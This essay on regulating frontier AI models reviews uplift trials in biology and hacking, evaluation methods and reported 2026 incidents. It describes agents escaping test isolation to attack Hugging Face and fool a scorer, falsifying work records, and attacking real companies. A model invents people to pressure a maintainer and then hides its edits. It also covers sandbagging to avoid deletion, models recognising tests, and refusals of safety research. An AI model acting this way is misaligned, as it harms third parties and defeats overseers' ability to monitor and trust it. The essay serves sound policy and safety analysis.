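The details are somewhat more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was clear enough to rule out chance in the full group. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

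The trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one process. But the trial also understates what a determined person could do with AI, since 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

### Why written and laboratory results disagree

In the same month as the laboratory results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that used only computers. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimated that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, at roughly 17 percent compared with 5 percent. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the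 four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

These models were also from mid-2025, so the difference comes from the tasks. Test questions are well formed, use an expert's vocabulary and include everything needed to answer them, whereas a novice in a laboratory first has to work out what to ask. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this even in tasks done on a computer, where models working alone often beat novices using them.

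Laboratory work also involves things easier to show than to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Unlike a test, which gives credit for each right answer, an experiment works only if every step does. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time will succeed only about 35 percent of the time.

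*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the records of one task and challenges a common explanation of the laboratory result. Many people had thought the barrier was tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the rest lacked hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had begun their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent among all 56.

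The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might have failed even with perfect advice. Still, models had often given wrong advice, and better models can remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely, but measuring how much would require another trial with novices.

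Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean two different things. One is basic techniques, which take days or weeks to learn and which thousands of students learn every year. The other is expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only the basic techniques, so lab inexperience offers little protection.

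Active Site's results support the first part of this better than the second. More than half of the internet group quickly learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 94 percent of all participants, counting those with and without AI, failed to complete the central sequence after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

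Machines may eventually do some of the handling. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote instructions for assembling DNA and a laboratory robot carried them out successfully. Anyone relying on this would still need access to such a robot.

### What newer models add

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from their developers. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write full instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

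The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions. Any one of the mistakes is enough to make a plan fail, so on this measure Mythos Preview had not yet raised anyone's chance of success. It may have brought success closer, since two more improvements of the same size would take the average to about zero. The trend is not smooth, however. People made fewer mistakes with the still older Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6, although they had an extra day with Opus 4.5.

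More than a dozen experts also tried to use Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic attacks, and rated its help on a scale of 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought the model helped most in the fields the user knew least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people don't notice errors outside their own field.

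In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company still thought the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than before.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September suggest that the gap between specialists and other scientists is narrowing. Five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic reports that these teams scored slightly higher, but that graders could not reliably tell them from the others. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

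But specialists were still better at catching the model's errors. Some of the quantities it gave were wrong by a factor of ten and others were guesses, and users who did not know enough to challenge it carried the mistakes forward. Biologists again gave it a median rating of 2. Of the three chemists Anthropic mentions, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0, which shows how much these ratings depend on who is on the panel.

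The British government has found a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models in official tests had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a working piece of DNA from start to finish. So for now, the evidence that models help is strongest for people who already have scientific training, though the largest laboratory trial of novices used models that are more than a year old.

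### Breaking into computers

Hacking requires no laboratory work, which is what most held back the novices in biology. A model can write an attack, run it, see what went wrong and try again, all on computers.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and developing an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

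The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could secure their software first. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that many other programs rely on, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

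The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and tells a model to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

By December, models were taking over a much harder network. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both of these OpenAI models did so without human help in every run that finished. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. The network's designers had secured it and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research.

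Some of the test conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended. No defenders were watching the network, and AISI has said that its networks generally lack both active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts. At a bank, an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access within minutes. The result is therefore a better guide to the danger for organisations where nobody is watching the network, such as a small hospital at night, than for those with a security team.

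Cost matters as much as the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker can afford thousands of attempts, and the first number in the uplift formula grows even if no new people take up hacking. An attacker who fails against one company can try the next, whereas a failed biology experiment can use up weeks and scarce materials.

Tests on real software show that models still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

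OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical for hacking. The rating is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company based the rating partly on expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a secure web browser and gained full control of a secure operating system. Those tests are better evidence of what an expert could do with the model than of what a novice could do.

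Any of these results may soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

### What attackers have done

Attackers use these tools. *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated hacking with AI as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes state-linked groups using AI for partly automated attacks. Two events in October 2026 show how hard it is to tell how much AI contributes.

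The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked beforehand. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites.

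Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The fixes and the shutdowns may have come in time, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. The people known to have used AI to find the flaws were the researchers who reported them.

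The other event was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Because the tool was Binance's, the theft is not a clear case of AI uplift. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element, and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

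If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence for restricting frontier models on grounds of uplift. North Korean hackers had already stolen billions in cryptocurrency through patience and deception. The case does show that a company can create a new way in for attackers by giving an AI tool access to its systems, and limiting who may use the strongest models would not solve that problem.

### Do defenders gain as much?

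Opponents of restrictions often argue that a model helps defenders as much as attackers, so withholding it leaves everyone less safe. This argument is much stronger for software than for disease.

Software developers have several advantages over attackers. They can run a model on their own code before they release it, and one correction protects everyone who installs it. They also know their code and can give the model all of it, which an attacker often can't do. The experience of companies that tried Mythos Preview supports this. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, and Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite human researchers. The model's skill at writing exploits also helped developers, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so they spend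 less time on false alarms.

Defenders may also be able to finish finding and fixing a program's serious flaws, since the number is finite. The curl result suggests that even a very strong model finds little in software that has been checked enough. If that holds for other software, better models could eventually leave attackers worse off.

Attackers can exploit a software flaw from the time it is discovered until everyone has fixed it. Publishing a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then target anyone who has not installed it. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into attacks, so the time users have to install a patch is shrinking. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, people would need to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Large technology companies may manage that, but a hospital can't patch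 an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer exists.

Giving defenders a head start makes sense for the same reason. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Anthropic's restricted release as a programme to do this, limited to a few major technology companies. But a head start helps only the defenders who get it, and it ends when attackers have a model about as good.

A defence against disease has to reach people's bodies. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the time went into trials and manufacturing. A model that could design a vaccine in an afternoon would have saved at most a few days, and several billion people would still have needed a dose.

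An attacker also needs only one pathogen that works, and can choose it in advance. Defenders may not know what it is until people fall ill, by which time it has spread.

AI also helps people defend against biological threats, and over many years better medical research may save more lives than biological attacks take. The teams that worked on the imaginary crop disease with Mythos 5.1 were designing a defence, and most of them thought they could not have done it without the model. But they produced only a plan, and somebody would still have had to breed the resistant crop, test it and persuade farmers to plant it. The defences that could be ready on the first day of an outbreak, such as stocks of masks and cleaner indoor air, depend mostly on whether governments have paid for them beforehand.

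## Danger from a model that nobody misuses

A model can also do harm that no person intended. Companies now use frontier models as agents that work alone for hours or days, running programs and choosing each next step. An agent may choose a step that its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Developers have lost control of a model when it acts against their intentions in ways they cannot readily stop.

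A model can be dangerous without hating people or wanting power. Developers train agents partly by setting them tasks and rewarding attempts that an automatic grader marks as successful. Graders make mistakes, so training also rewards tricks that fool them, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a program in a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. That cheating was harmless because the program could reach nothing outside the game, but a frontier model that is good at hacking can reach much more.

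### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had set up the test so that the agents had no internet access and could not communicate with each other. They got around both restrictions and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

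Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

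Many of these agents had been stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. It did not, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

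The agents caused limited harm. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though this did not affect customer data or products. The Decoder reported that they had compromised credentials on four other platforms, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. An OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious this was.

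Some agents left, writing that the attack was unethical, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorised but carried on. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and managed it on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they were trying to fool the scorer. But a record altered to fool a scorer can also mislead a human investigator.

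OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which did not cover whether its safeguards were effective. The only evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

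In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack an imaginary company that shared its name with a real one. The model attacked the real company, downloaded data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to enter that company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into other people's systems after it had failed to abandon its task.

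Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, a harness being the software through which a model acts. The models had received false information and apparently treated it as true.

By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points partway through its run. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

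Anthropic concluded that two faults had contributed: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task. Anthropic also reran the research model that had stopped on its own, and found that the model usually kept attacking.

Anthropic found no sign in these cases that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal except the task. It believes none of the cases would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But it acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

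### The British test

The same month, models took unsanctioned actions in a hacking test for which Britain's AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages for other agents, some of which found and used them. Anthropic's four cases were more reassuring because no model was found to have concealed anything or coordinated with others.

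The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But AISI said that several cases had come close to harm, and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented it.

AISI partly blamed its own test, because faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

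Newer models have done better. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from models suspecting they are being tested.

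### Loss of control or faulty tests

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss of control possible. Twenty advocacy groups went further in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that the summer's events should make it clear that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks.

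Others mainly blame bad engineering, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In every case, people had told a model to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, as saying that AI safety would be solved in the open, with broad access to AI for defenders, a view that points away from restriction.

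Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would leave seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. Isolation is also less dependable than Anthropic's cases suggest. Anthropic's models were connected by mistake, but OpenAI had isolated its models and they found previously unknown flaws in the barrier. Such a barrier has to keep improving as models get better at finding flaws.

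Whether these were cases of loss of control depends on what "readily stop" means. The models acted against their developers' intentions, but people could stop them once they noticed, and AISI did so within about an hour. However, OpenAI took at least a week to realise what its models had done, and Anthropic found its January case about seven months late. Nobody can readily stop something they don't know about, so it seems fair to call at least the OpenAI incident an early, mild case of loss of control.

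These incidents are still far from mass casualties. No model involved is known to have resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal unrelated to its task. The incidents make a strong case for rules on how companies test and run their models, but a weaker one for banning a model outright, because the need for a ban depends on whether isolation and monitoring can keep up with more capable models. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave well, and that developers still need to find out why the models misbehaved.

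### Why release is too late

A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Even a review before the hacking tests would have come after the problem began. According to OpenAI's timeline, one agent left a message for other agents on 12 May and another reached the internet on 26 May, both during training.

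When governments were first writing rules for frontier models, *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued that a company can still lose an unreleased dangerous model to thieves or deploy it by accident. It therefore recommended that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development. The 2026 incidents add another danger, which is harder to dismiss as speculation because the unreleased model itself did the damage.

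Testing a model before release can also be dangerous, because evaluators switch off its safeguards to measure its full capabilities, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all done. A law that requires such tests therefore requires someone to run the model in its most dangerous state. Models should still be tested before release, but this danger is a reason to regulate the conditions of testing, and perhaps to begin with weaker versions of a model.

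The ARI letter called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Such a rule would cover more than one that applied only to release, but officials would have to know which models a company was running, and it could delay much harmless work. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed. This suggests that serious incidents of this kind are rare in a company's ordinary work, though it does not give a failure rate, because most of the models in those records had no route to the internet.

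### When models do the research

AI companies use their models to write code, design experiments and interpret the results. If better models make this research faster, they help produce still better models, which speed it up again. The supply of chips and the months that large training runs take would still limit progress, but the models' abilities might grow faster than people can test them or build protections. The models could then be dangerous even if each one did what its developers asked, because the developers would no longer understand what they were approving.

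AISI warns that if models misbehave while doing safety research, later models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect. It has built simulations of work inside an AI company to test whether models sabotage such research. Early tests of four models found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research.

People also depend on models to check what other models have done. The investigators at OpenAI had more than a thousand extremely long records to examine, and METR says they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Anthropic's first search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed the January case. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

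For these reasons, some safety policies treat automated research as a danger in its own right, even if the model knows nothing about weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts a model as Critical if, for example, it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The company is then supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This threshold measures the speed-up directly, but a company can confirm that it has crossed it only after several months of such progress, by which time it may have built the models that the threshold was meant to delay. The framework also has an earlier trigger, a model that works as a superhuman research scientist, but the company would need a test it trusts to identify one.

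## Whether tests can find a dangerous model in time

A government that blocks a model before it has hurt anyone is acting on a prediction. It has to judge what the model can do and how likely people, or the model itself, are to do harm with that ability. Tests help mostly with judging what the model can do.

### How evaluators make a prediction

Evaluators have five main kinds of evidence.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usual time | Who runs it |
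|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A model with its safeguards off, a set of tasks, tools and a computing budget | The share of tasks it completes | Hours to days | Developers, AISI, specialist firms |
| Expert probing | Specialists who use the model on a dangerous problem or a harmless substitute | Graded plans, ratings and lists of errors | Days to weeks | Developers and the specialists they hire |
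| Test of safeguards | The model as customers will get it, and people trying to jailbreak it | The jailbreaks they find and the hours each took | Hours to weeks | Developers, AISI, outside testers |
| Uplift trial | Volunteers working with and without the model | The difference in their success rates | Weeks to months | Nonprofits, research organisations, developers |
| Forecast from training compute | Results from smaller models and the planned size of the next one | Expected average performance | Days, before training starts | Mostly developers |

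Evaluators can rerun a capability evaluation whenever training produces a new version of a model, but uplift trials can't keep up. By the time the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out, developers had released newer models.

Expert probing reveals more about why a model falls short. In a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. According to results quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees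 that the model fell short of Anthropic's next biological threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that exercises like this will identify the first truly dangerous model in advance.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards, but these tests show only how well a safeguard works where the company has applied it. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company then changed its past rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk to a worse one.

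Only the forecast from training compute is available before the model exists. Developers train a series of small models, measure how badly each one predicts text, and fit a curve such as

error = a × (training compute)<sup>−b</sup> + c

Here c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the error by about 11 percent. OpenAI used this method to accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

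The curve forecasts how well a model will predict text, but nobody has a reliable formula for converting that into how well it can troubleshoot a virus culture. The curve also assumes that training methods stay the same. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the change.

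None of these methods produces a probability of catastrophe. To get one, somebody has to combine the results with estimates of who would attempt an attack and what would stop them. Jackson and colleagues describe doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading to it. A new test result then changes the estimate for every later step. The other numbers are hard to fill in and mostly come from experts' guesses. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it.

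### Why it is harder to show that a model can't do something

A single success can show that a model has an ability. A failure may mean only that the evaluator did not try hard enough.

A model that fails at a hacking task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 3 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect 30 successes. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 a run in AISI's test, and at that price 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000.

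Weak prompting can hide a model's ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could leave another doing little better than chance. An evaluator who used those questions would have concluded that the second model lacked the skill.

The model can also change after the test. The CFG think tank article cited earlier in support of regulation before development describes research in which a few training examples, at a cost of about $200, were enough to remove a model's safeguards. It also reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that supporting software and tools could bring out dangerous abilities, including hacking and deception. A company can retest a closed model whenever it adds a tool, but nobody can retest every altered copy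 of an open-weight model.

Some tests have become too easy to distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, because models get almost everything right. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have reached this point, and the company seemed noticeably less confident than before when it rated that risk "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if experts still disagree months later about whether models have crossed it.

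A model can also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Cheating can distort results in the other direction, by making a model look better at the set task than it is. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests, and treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. An evaluator would also want to know that a model can break into the grader, even if its score on the set task is misleading.

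### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it sabotages its user's work. Evaluators can no longer safely assume that a frontier model believes their scenarios are real, though the figure does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result.

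Li and colleagues measured how well 12 slightly older models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

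Raman and colleagues propose that a developer stop scaling up a model once it can identify tests at least 60 percent of the time. That limit looks very strict given these results. A score of 0.76 implies that, with the right cut-off, a model could correctly sort at least 65 percent of an even mix of records, so all 12 models would have exceeded the limit.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it, so reading its output is a poor way to detect this awareness. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations but mentioned being evaluated more often.

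There is less evidence on how far awareness changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which models could complete a task by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. If Fable 5.2's result holds more widely, an evaluator whose test is easy to recognise might underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

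Tests of models that control robots gave less consistent results. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others, but suspecting a test did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. A model that suspects a test still has to guess what the evaluator wants. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

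Anthropic looked for the effect of test awareness in Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much, so readers can't correct the results for the effect.

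Good behaviour in a test has therefore lost more of its value as evidence than bad behaviour has. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation, since Mythos 5 often had no valid grounds for that belief. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims wherever a model behaves differently in tests and in use. A company might then be able to say only that its model behaved well in tests the model could recognise, which would give a regulator little reassurance.

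Capability evaluations are harder for a model to fool than tests of its behavior. A model can look well behaved by behaving well during the test, but to hide an ability it must deliberately and convincingly fail tasks it could do.

### What a wrong result costs

Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

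| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30 percent, are dangerous. Most alarms are false even though the test is fairly good, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. Of the 865 models that pass, ten are dangerous. A pass therefore cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent, which is useful but still far from zero.

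A false alarm loses the developer sales and keeps a useful model from its customers, some of whom may be doing medical research or fixing software. If seven in ten alarms are false, officials may also start to ignore them. If the tests miss a dangerous model, thousands of people could die.

Blocking every flagged model would stop 95 safe models along with 40 dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times the damage of blocking a safe one (95 ÷ 40). The models that passed include 855 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones, so blocking them too is worthwhile if the ratio is above about 86 (855 ÷ 10). The test can therefore change the decision only when the ratio of damages falls between these two values. Someone who expects a dangerous model to kill millions of people will not be reassured by a pass, which is consistent with these figures.

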